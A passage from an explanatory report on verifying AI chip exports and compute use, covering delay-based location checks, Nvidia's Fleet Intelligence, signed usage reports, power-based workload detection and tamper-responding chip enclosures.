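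The measured time includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing took 5 milliseconds, the chip could appear up to 750 km farther away than it is. The verifier could subtract that time only if it was sure that nobody could make the chip sign faster.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km. Light in a vacuum travels at about 300,000 km a second, which raises the limit to 150 km. The formula is:

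maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply 2 ms after sending a request. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip can be no more than 300 km away. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in mainland China. The Chinese city of Sanya, on the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 13.3 ms in a vacuum and 20 ms in fibre.

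The next table shows the longest reply time that would rule out the chip being in a prohibited city. The distances in the last two rows come from IAPS.

| Landmark server | City to rule out | Distance | Limit at vacuum speed | Limit at fibre speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Sanya, China | 2,000 km | 13.3 ms | 20 ms |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 4 ms | 6 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 0.7 ms | 1 ms |

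A few landmark servers may be enough for all of South America, because it is far from any country under a US chip embargo, such as China or Russia. Near the border of an embargoed country, the verifier needs a server in almost every large city, because a chip has to be very close to a server to reply in under a millisecond.

IAPS illustrates the method with real network delays to Osaka, Japan. A round trip between Osaka and a data centre in Tokyo takes about 9.3 ms. At fibre speed, a chip that replied this quickly would be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. A round trip between Osaka and Shanghai takes about 48.5 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. A chip with that delay could be in China or elsewhere, so the verifier would have to investigate.

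If the check assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, however, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows to about 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai. An honest owner in Tokyo would then fail the check. Based on a moderate amount of experimenting, IAPS thinks this stricter assumption might cause honest owners to fail more than half the time. Adding a landmark server in Tokyo would solve the problem there.

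### Slower and faster replies

The owner of a chip can easily delay its replies, but this only enlarges the area where the chip might be. A smuggler in Sanya can make a chip reply to a server in Singapore in 30 ms instead of 20, but not in 10. The check therefore has to treat a slow reply as a failure to confirm the location, because if it cleared every chip that was not provably in China, a smuggler could evade it by delaying the replies.

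Slow replies also have harmless causes, such as the indirect routes that internet traffic often takes. IAPS found that messages from Seoul took an average of about 350 ms to reach both Shanghai and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times farther away. If that is the round-trip time, the formula gives a maximum distance of more than 50,000 km, which exceeds the Earth's circumference and so doesn't rule out any location.

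Delays can cause larger errors if the verifier estimates a chip's most likely position instead of setting a maximum distance. Someone who delays the replies to some landmark servers more than others can shift the estimate. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of going undetected. The verifier does not need an exact position to catch smugglers, so it can avoid this weakness by using only maximum distances.

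Making replies faster is harder. A smuggler could lease "dark fibre", an unused optical line that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a smuggler with servers worth half a million dollars each might well afford. But light travels no faster in a leased fibre than in any other, so the limit of 100 km per millisecond still holds.

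Dark fibre can defeat a verifier that assumes normal internet speeds. The unsigned proposal would have the landmark servers time messages to one another and use the results to convert delays into distances. Suppose the verifier concluded from these tests that a signal in Southeast Asia covers at most 60 km per millisecond of round trip. A 25 ms reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which rules out Sanya. But a chip in Sanya could reply within 25 ms over a fairly direct line of leased dark fibre, and the verifier would wrongly clear it.

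Radio and laser links through the air can be faster than fibre, so only a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum is completely safe. The verifier has to choose between this limit, which causes more false alarms, and one based on fibre speed, which a well-equipped smuggler could exploit. Landmark servers near customers make the choice easier, because correctly located chips close to a server can pass even the vacuum limit.

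An attacker might also break into a landmark server and change its recorded times. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the servers let an attacker shift the estimated position by about 700 km. If the verifier accepts a chip's location on the basis of a single fast reply, the attacker needs to control only one server. The verifier could instead require fast replies to two servers run by different companies, much as the IAEA uses two independent measures on material that is hard to re-measure.

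### Copied keys and hardware fingerprints

The method depends on the device key staying inside the chip. A smuggler could move a chip to Sanya and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in its place. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each random number to Sanya and wait at least 13 ms for the signature. If it had a copy of the key, it could sign the number itself and reply in 2 ms, and the landmark server would measure the distance to the computer instead of the chip.

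*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by small manufacturing differences instead of a key. The program makes different parts of a chip try to increase a shared counter at the same time, and records the order in which they succeed. The order varies between chips and depends on a starting number from the verifier, so the owner cannot reuse an old answer. In a test on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 per cent.

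The result is encouraging, but the test is too slow for an accurate distance check. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the verifier would have to subtract from the reply time. An owner who ran the program 1 per cent faster would save 29 ms, enough for a signal to make two round trips between Singapore and Sanya. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might speed up the program or overclock the chip.

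The manufacturer would also have to record each chip's answers before selling it. Daily checks for five years would need 1,825 starting numbers, and running each one eight times, as in the test, would take nearly 12 hours per chip. The test also covered only 24 chips, while a verifier might have to tell hundreds of thousands apart. For now, protecting the key is probably the better option.

### Tests and costs

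According to Transformer, the prototype location check on Nvidia's H100 chips used landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. This suggests that a verifier could start without building its own network. Transformer does not say how precisely the prototype located the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the prototype a rudimentary version of the approach.

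A test on a rented Nvidia B200 gives some idea of the precision. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed signals to the chip from 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 ms, so the chip was at most 79 km away from it, given the speed of light in fibre. Together the measurements placed the chip within 44 km of the advertised data centre and ruled out 11 other sites around the world. They discarded one device because its time was impossibly short for its registered location, which was wrong. A verifier would also have to check the positions of its own landmark servers.

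Precision was much lower where landmarks were sparse. For an older V100 chip, the error was up to 270 km. Alpay and Alpay instead timed signals from a rented machine in Sofia, Bulgaria, to 30 distant servers. The tightest limit was 3,168 km, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia.

These results apply to cooperative owners. The tests timed the network connection to the rented machine rather than a signed reply from the chip, so they leave out the time a chip needs to sign. Still, the B200 result suggests that network timing is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from China by a wide margin.

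Estimates of the cost vary mainly with the number of landmark servers and the price of each.

| Source | Landmark servers | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS (2024) | Several dozen at most | Less than $1 million to set up and run for several years |
| Transformer | 100–500 | About $25,000 per server a year |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Not specified | Less than $1 million for the chips' software; $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers |

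The last two estimates agree, since 100 servers at $25,000 a year each cost $2.5 million and 500 cost $12.5 million. Avellar and Grunewald cite the IAPS paper for their figures, but it assumes a much lower annual cost of $2,000 to $6,500 per server, an estimate it calls "extremely tentative".

Even the highest estimate is small compared with the value of the chips. Spread over 100,000 chips, $12.5 million a year would come to $125 per chip. None of these figures includes the cost of investigating chips that fail the check, which might well be higher. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the House committee's version would also require $12 million of federal spending from 2026 to 2031. According to a second-hand report in Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September 2026 that location checks were the cheapest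 of the bill's options, which is consistent with these estimates.

### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for data centres. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each computer that contains Nvidia chips. The agent sends telemetry (readings from the chips) to an online service that Nvidia runs, including temperature, power use, memory errors and how busy each chip is. The customer can view these readings on a dashboard and set up alerts, for example so that it can replace a failing chip before it stops working.

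Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. The company says the agent can only read data and cannot change the computer's settings. This should reassure honest customers, but it does not prevent a smuggler from editing the agent to report false readings.

Fleet Intelligence checks the chips through attestation, in which another Nvidia service examines each chip's signed measurements every day, or whenever the customer asks, and returns a pass or fail. The signature makes these measurements harder to fake than the rest of the telemetry.

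Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper, the oldest of the three generations, includes the H100 and H200, which many data centres still use. The H100 can sign attestations, since NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* gives customers instructions for attesting it. Extending Fleet Intelligence's attestation to Hopper might therefore require mostly software changes, though Nvidia has not said whether it intends to make them.

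Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's requirement of 30 November 2026 applies to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to CBS News, the tool's results will support audits by the US Commerce Department.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that supplies Nvidia chips in Malaysia, called the new American rules and safeguards "another hurdle". But he told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval to buy chips. A smuggler who can buy through a reseller without becoming a neocloud would not have to decide whether to adopt Fleet Intelligence.

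Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 monitored processors does not show how many are in countries where smuggling is likely, or how many belong to generations that support attestation.

Nvidia has also disclosed little about how the tool finds a chip's location. Its May 2026 description explains the attestation in some detail but does not mention signal delays. It says that customers can group their computers by physical location, which could mean that they enter the location themselves. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a method based on delays to its own servers, which will reportedly start with Blackwell chips. Nvidia's published descriptions of the tool do not give its precision, the servers' positions, the signal speed it assumes or any results of tests against an owner who cheats.

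According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling. The November announcement made clear that Nvidia intends the tool to counter smuggling.

### China and the H20

In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. Transformer links their concern to the Chip Security Act. In August, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) published a commentary suggesting that American chips might already contain functions to monitor or restrict their use. It attributed this to "U.S. intelligence insights".

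Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches or backdoors. It repeated the denial when it announced Fleet Intelligence in December, and added that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology". That can be true even though a chip can be located. The hardware contains a key for signing messages, but using it to measure a distance requires installing software and connecting the chip to a network, so an owner who does neither doesn't reveal the chip's location.

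The distinction became less reassuring once Nvidia made the software compulsory for some customers. They still install it themselves, but they can no longer refuse it without losing good standing with their supplier. The requirement gives foreign buyers a reason to ask what else an American supplier might later require, though it does not show that the H20 contained a hidden tracking function in 2025.

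The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the American proposals to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for the government to read messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is a useful warning about mandatory security features, but a location check is much less intrusive than access to people's messages. The chip's signed reply contains a random number and reveals roughly where the chip is.

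The IAEA reduces similar suspicions by agreeing with the state beforehand on its cameras and on the kind of information that leaves the plant. Buyers of the H20 had no comparable agreement with the US government. They could inspect an agent's published code, but they had to rely largely on Nvidia's word about the chip's hardware.

### Silent and offline chips

A location check works only while a chip has power and a network connection. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, it therefore cannot locate a chip that is on a ship or in a warehouse. Transformer reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. Many smuggled chips may therefore never respond to a check. To notice that they are missing, the verifier would need a registry of all chips sold and a deadline for each chip's first response.

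A chip that has been responding for months may stop because it broke down, the owner changed the firewall, or a smuggler unplugged it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of hardware failures. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year. If 400 stopped responding in one week, an investigator would be right to suspect something other than routine hardware failure. But someone who stole about one chip a week would only roughly double the normal yearly losses, and might escape notice for some time.

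Fleet Intelligence could help to separate these cases. A chip that reported memory errors for several days before it stopped reporting probably failed, while one that stopped without any sign of a fault would deserve a closer look. The IAEA similarly uses state-of-health messages to learn why an instrument has stopped recording. But the IAEA controls the instrument that sends those messages, whereas the chip's owner controls the computer that runs Nvidia's agent, so a thief who planned ahead could fake the memory errors.

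A hospital or defence company might also have a legitimate reason to keep its chips offline, such as protecting sensitive data. At such places, the verifier could use the bill's on-site audits instead. The unsigned proposal would require owners to report when they sell a chip or take it out of service, but this would help only if owners report honestly.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest another method that works without a network connection. The US government would pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them to the nearest American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A technician could check each chip and return it. An owner who no longer had the chips could not pass this test, and the government would not need to enter the building. Yet two days may be long enough to fly a single chip from southern China back to Singapore. Repeated requests for several chips at once would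 make this riskier and more expensive.

Chips could also check one another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm that their neighbours are still present. The remaining machines would detect a theft unless the thief moved the whole group. The method shows that the machines are together but not where they are, so it would work best alongside an occasional audit or location check.

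### What a valid reply leaves out

The device key identifies a chip much as the scratches and solder inside a metal cap seal identify the seal. But an IAEA inspector also checks whether anyone has opened the seal or the drum. A correct signature shows only that something with the key answered. It would be the same if the owner had opened the computer, replaced other parts or attached a probe.

Attestation adds a check on the chip's software, but not on the server's case. This may not matter much in many export cases, where the question is whether the chip is in China rather than whether someone has opened the server. It matters more if opening the server lets the owner copy the key, because all later location checks would be worthless.

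A broken seal stays on the drum, where an inspector can examine it and ask the operator about it. When a chip stops responding, however, the verifier has no object to examine, and other evidence may disappear before anyone arrives.

### When the seller is the verifier

Nvidia sells the chips, puts the keys in them, runs the service that checks the chips' signatures, and decides which results count as a pass. The IAEA, by contrast, does not sell plutonium or earn money when a state passes an inspection. If Fleet Intelligence found that 5,000 chips had vanished from a large customer's data centre, Nvidia would have to choose between protecting the export rules and its future sales.

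American law gives Nvidia some reason to act on signs of diversion. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a seller is generally not liable for what happens after someone else resells its chips, unless it knew that the buyer planned to divert them. A seller that sees warning signs must ask questions, and it may not deliberately avoid finding out. A location tool would provide such warnings, so Nvidia could face penalties for ignoring them. But because liability depends on what a seller knows, the law also gives sellers a reason not to build a very revealing tool unless the government requires one.

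Nvidia's involvement also has practical advantages. The company knows its hardware better than any outside inspector and already has a relationship with the customers. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security could not easily run daily checks on hundreds of thousands of chips themselves. The IAEA also relies on some instruments that operators own, but it requires authentication that lets it draw its own conclusions.

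Commerce could apply the same principle to chips. Anyone with the public number can check a signature, so another organisation could run the landmark servers and test the replies without learning any chip's secret key. Accredited auditors, whom Avellar and Grunewald also propose, could investigate the failures. Nvidia would supply the technology without deciding whether its own customers had passed. The auditors would still depend on Nvidia for the list that matches each public number to a chip, so they would need to compare that list with shipping records and chips they had examined on site.

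## Attesting what a chip has been used for

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not what the chip is computing there. That is enough to enforce an export rule based on destination, but not a treaty that limits how states train AI models, or the EU AI Act, which places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that developers report these operation counts themselves, and that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check them.

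### What a usage report could contain

O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would sign statements about their own activity. The simplest statement would give the number of hours a chip had run. A count of operations would be more useful, because a chip can be on while doing very little. The chip could also report which other chips it was connected to. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed, so the size of the connected group, or cluster, is a clue to what the owner is doing.

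The most detailed report would link a result to the program that produced it. For example, a signed certificate could state that a particular model came from particular code and data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a limited open-source version already exists.

The detail a verifier needs depends on the rule. Operating hours don't show whether a chip was used for a weather forecast or a training run. An operation count can help enforce the 10²⁵ threshold, but only if the verifier knows which operations belong to which model. To confirm that a developer ran a required safety test on the model it released, the verifier would need something like the certificate.

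### From the chip's counters to the verifier

Suppose an owner declares that it used 1,000 chips throughout March to train a certain model. Meters in each chip would count its operations, and a protected part of the chip would collect the counts and sign them with the device key. The verifier would check the signatures, add up the counts and compare the total with the declaration. Current chips have some of these features.

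| Link | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Nvidia's H100 counts operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power use | Protection against an owner who falsifies the counts |
| Signing | Chips have device keys and sign statements about their condition | Signed counts of use |
| Completeness | Management software shows the owner which chips are connected | Proof that the owner has left out no chip and no report |
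| Comparison | A verifier can check signatures | A reliable way to match the counts to a declared program |

The H100's counters were a debugging tool and software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an owner who cheats. NVIDIA offers an open-source toolkit for attesting its chips, but the toolkit's introduction describes checks on the integrity of the computing environment and does not mention operation counts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the tamper-resistant connections and attested monitoring software that would join the counters to the signature do not yet exist. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

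Even with perfect meters, an owner could delete a report it wanted to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could keep a running count of its reports in memory that the owner cannot reset. If a chip's latest report was number 58 and the verifier had received only 57 reports, the verifier would know that one was missing. The chip would also have to record any periods when it ran software without the meter. Neither measure would reveal a chip that the verifier did not know about.

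### Counting the operations in a training run

Without signed counts, a verifier can estimate the size of a training run:

operations = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. If 10,000 of them run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is:

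10,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations

This is just over the EU threshold. If the owner leaves a tenth of the chips out of the report, the reported total falls to 0.97 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, even though the signatures from the other 9,000 chips are all genuine. The true total is 11 per cent higher than the reported one.

The verifier could not detect the missing chips from the total, because a small error in the utilisation figure has the same effect. At 36 per cent utilisation instead of 40, all 10,000 chips would also perform 0.97 × 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, hardware and software, and that training commonly reaches about 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the 10,000 chips would perform 1.35 × 10²⁵ operations.

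Operation counters would remove the need to guess the utilisation, but a rule would still have to say what counts as an operation. An A100 can perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Training programs often repeat a calculation instead of fetching the earlier result from memory, and the counter would include the repeats.

Baker and colleagues also propose working from the other direction. The verifier measures how long the chips ran, perhaps with electricity meters, and subtracts the time that the declared work should have taken:

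chip-hours unaccounted for = chip-hours run − declared operations ÷ (hourly rated speed × utilisation)

In the example, 10,000 chips run for 24 million chip-hours. If the owner declares 0.97 × 10²⁵ operations, that work should have taken about 21.6 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, which leaves 2.4 million unexplained. This gap is similar to material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant, but the margin of error is much larger, since the owner could explain away a 10 per cent gap as the result of slightly inefficient software. To limit this excuse, the verifier could assume high utilisation and give honest owners technical help to reach it.

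An owner could also divide the work among several cloud companies so that no single report looked large. Ansari cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train the language model BLOOM could in theory have been split into 58 pieces of 10²² each. Unless the companies shared their records, none of them would see the whole run.

### The six approaches of Baker and colleagues

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four tasks. The verifier must establish that the declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. They describe six approaches and argue that a full version of each could cover all four tasks.

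| Approach | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of use | Flaws in the chip may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Difficult to install and interpret |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings, combined with re-running samples of the work | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
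| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Network taps and analogue sensors are separate devices that engineers attach to or near the chips. Chip makers compete on speed and may neglect security, but a separate device can be simple, and both sides can examine its design. Engineers can also add some of these devices to existing chips. Replacing four million H100s that had insecure built-in features would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. But precise monitoring might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

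The personnel-based approaches need no new hardware, so governments could introduce them sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, and these lists probably omit many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Any of these contributors or workers might notice a violation. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, which could shrink further as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

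As with the IAEA's seals and cameras, combining several ways of verifying chip use helps only if they do not all fail for the same reason. If the verifier uses the same list of chips to decide which usage reports to expect and where to install power sensors, a chip missing from the list escapes both. An employee who has seen the unlisted chips could still report them.

The four tasks also need roughly equal attention, because a cheater will exploit whichever has the weakest checks. If a verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching misuse in known data centres but a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, it effectively has a 30 per cent chance of catching a state that can build in secret. Usage reports cannot raise that figure, because hidden data centres do not submit them.

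Baker and colleagues expect the technical approaches to remain possible to circumvent until substantial further research is done. Ansari's ratings support this. He used published studies to rate 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspections and cloud companies' billing records are deployable now. He rated operation counting on the chip, attestation of the program and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. These three are also among the mechanisms an international treaty would need most.

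### What remains after the computation

The IAEA's unattended monitors measure a property of the material, such as the radiation plutonium emits, so an inspector who finds a gap in the record can usually measure the plutonium again. By contrast, a chip that has trained a forbidden model has no known physical mark that would distinguish it from one used to forecast the weather. The owner can also copy the trained model's file to another country and delete the original. A gap in a chip's usage record is therefore more like the gap in Iran's centrifuge count, which inspectors may be unable to fill later, than a broken seal on a drum whose contents they can measure again.

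A working chip leaves a trace that a sensor can record. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current that a single Nvidia H200 drew while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even when the models were new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that one disguise reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, though a second test restored it to at least 98 per cent.

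Kimpson tried to detect hidden training without having to anticipate every disguise. He recorded an H200 doing only permitted work, which was inference and idling, and had the software flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The verifier would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause.

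The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out some permitted activity, the monitor raises constant alarms and the verifier can see that something is wrong. If the owner corrupts the recording, the monitor may miss hidden training. The verifier can test the monitor by running some known training, but this does not expose every kind of corruption. Kimpson also used only one chip and a very small model, and did not test an owner who adapted to the detector.

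A meter on a data centre's main power supply may be enough to detect a large training run. Chips that train a model together work in synchronised steps, so their combined power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in simulated data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Only one of the eight disguises worked well. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much computation. A cheater might accept that, but would need more chips or more time, either of which could attract attention.

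Inferring the amount of computation from power use is harder. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. Suppose the declared work could use anywhere from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours. An owner who does it with 80 can use the other 20 for hidden work, and the meter reading of 100 will look normal. Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of covert computation, calculated the largest amount that could be hidden this way on A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most computation the chips could have done in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.

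That figure is a deliberately cautious upper limit, but a schedule based on the measurements could hide at least 41% of capacity. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example can perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, so 41% would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, about as much as the whole declared run. The upper limit fell to 5.9% with the strictest additional conditions, which included letting the verifier repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions. That would still be 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in the example.

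Network taps would record the data that passes between chips. A connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap would have to store only samples or process the data immediately. Connections between chips within a server are about ten times faster, and tapping them would require changes to proprietary hardware. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier would also need the key. The verifier would then have to work out from the traffic whether the chips ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

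A verifier can check a training run without a sensor by re-running samples of it. During training, the owner saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals. The verifier later picks pairs of consecutive snapshots at random, repeats the training between them on trusted computers, and checks that the result is about the same. The results may not match exactly, because the same program can give slightly different results on different hardware. If there were 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeated 20, this would take 2 per cent of the original computation. If a tenth of the intervals were false, the verifier would have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one of them.

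However, a record that joined parts of two genuine runs might be false only at the join, which a small sample would probably miss, so the verifier would also need quick tests that it could apply to every interval. Re-running can confirm only what the owner has declared and saved, so the verifier has nothing to repeat if the owner keeps no record of a forbidden run.

These methods rely on a sensor that was recording during the work or on files that the owner kept, and none of them finds a trace in the chip afterwards. They are also better at identifying training than at identifying forbidden training. If a treaty allowed one model and banned another of the same size and design because of its training data, the two training runs might have nearly identical power use. Baker and colleagues point out that sorting work into broad types is too coarse for such rules.

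### Keeping models and data confidential

To check a declaration in full, a verifier would need the model, its training data and the code, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. A photograph from an IAEA camera may reveal a trade secret about a centrifuge, but a competitor would still have to build the centrifuge, whereas a copied model works as well as the original. The records a verifier checks may also contain users' private questions to the model.

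One proposed answer is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted and makes it available only to a program that both sides have approved. The company supplies its model and the verifier supplies its tests. The chip runs the tests and signs the result, and neither side sees what the other supplied. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. But the protection depends on the hardware being secure, and by Intel's count, 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies.

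Alternatively, the two sides could set up a small trusted cluster that both guard. The verifier would provide and run the computers so it could trust the results. The company would control the room around them, block radio signals and check what people carried out. Large amounts of data could enter, but only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" could leave.

Telling the verifier only whether a model passed or failed each test also helps with a disagreement over who may see the tests. A company that knows the tests in advance can prepare a model that passes, but one that doesn't may fear that the verifier will use them to extract secrets. The verifier can learn very little from each pass or fail.

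Separate sensors raise the same concern, even though they never read the company's files. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which observers worked out a model's structure from the magnetic field around a chip. A power recording detailed enough to identify training might also reveal something about how the company trains. Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA's practice of having inspectors read the instruments on site while the owner watches. Alternatively, the sensor could report only whether power use matched the declaration, but inspectors would then have less evidence for investigating an alarm, as with the IAEA's older enrichment monitor, which gave only a yes-or-no answer.

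## Tamper-responding enclosures and the owner's physical access

Location checks and usage reports are only as reliable as the secret key that signs them, and a chip's owner can take the chip to a laboratory and try to extract that key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call key extraction the main security issue for remote location checks. One proposed remedy is an enclosure that erases the key, or destroys the chip, when someone tries to break in.

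### The flexHEG proposal

ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a study of a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two additions to an AI chip: a secure enclosure around the chip and its memory, and a small separate computer inside the enclosure, called the guarantee processor, that sits between the chip and everything outside.

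All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can record what the chip receives and which other chips it works with. It can also read part of the chip's internal state. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), suggests that the processor could repeat a small random sample of the chip's calculations to check that it is doing the declared work. This might take about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

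The guarantee processor can also block work, for example by refusing to exchange data with chips outside an approved group or by halting a training run at an agreed number of operations. But it can only distinguish between uses that involve different computations, so it can't detect whether a user searching a program for security flaws wants to repair them or exploit them.

A flexHEG could sign statements about the chip's work without blocking any of it, and Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-indicating enclosure is enough for that purpose. If the device has to prevent forbidden work, the enclosure must be tamper-responding, because otherwise the owner could disable the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

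### Who approves the rules

The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them. The authorised parties could be the owner alone or a group of states. If five of seven states had to sign, any three could block a new rule by refusing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole program might need a larger majority than changing a number within a set range.

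An owner might decline to install a stricter rule, so the processor would stop the chip unless it received a regular update, perhaps every three months. Owners could still ignore a new rule until the next update was due. A shorter interval would reduce this delay but make more work for them. The update could arrive by any route, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

Regular updates also give the signatories a way to shut chips down. If five of the seven states had to approve every renewal, any three could eventually stop all the chips by refusing. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a minimum level of use that nobody could revoke. The level would be hard to choose, because a generous minimum would weaken the rules and a very low one would do little to protect owners. If someone later found a security flaw in the permanent version, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

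North Korea could cut the IAEA's seals and keep using its reactor, but a state that opened its flexHEG enclosures would lose the chips if the tamper response worked. A state with its own chip factories could still leave the agreement gradually by making chips without enclosures.

### Detecting an intrusion and responding to it

Engineers could detect an intrusion by embedding a mesh of fine wires in the enclosure wall and measuring its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through the mesh. Other sensors could detect radiation, laser light or a sudden change in temperature. A battery would keep the sensors running when the chip had no other power.

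Petrie and colleagues would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The separation should partly reassure buyers who fear a kill switch, though the signatories could still stop a chip by withholding its updates.

The possible responses differ in what they tell a distant verifier and what they leave the owner.

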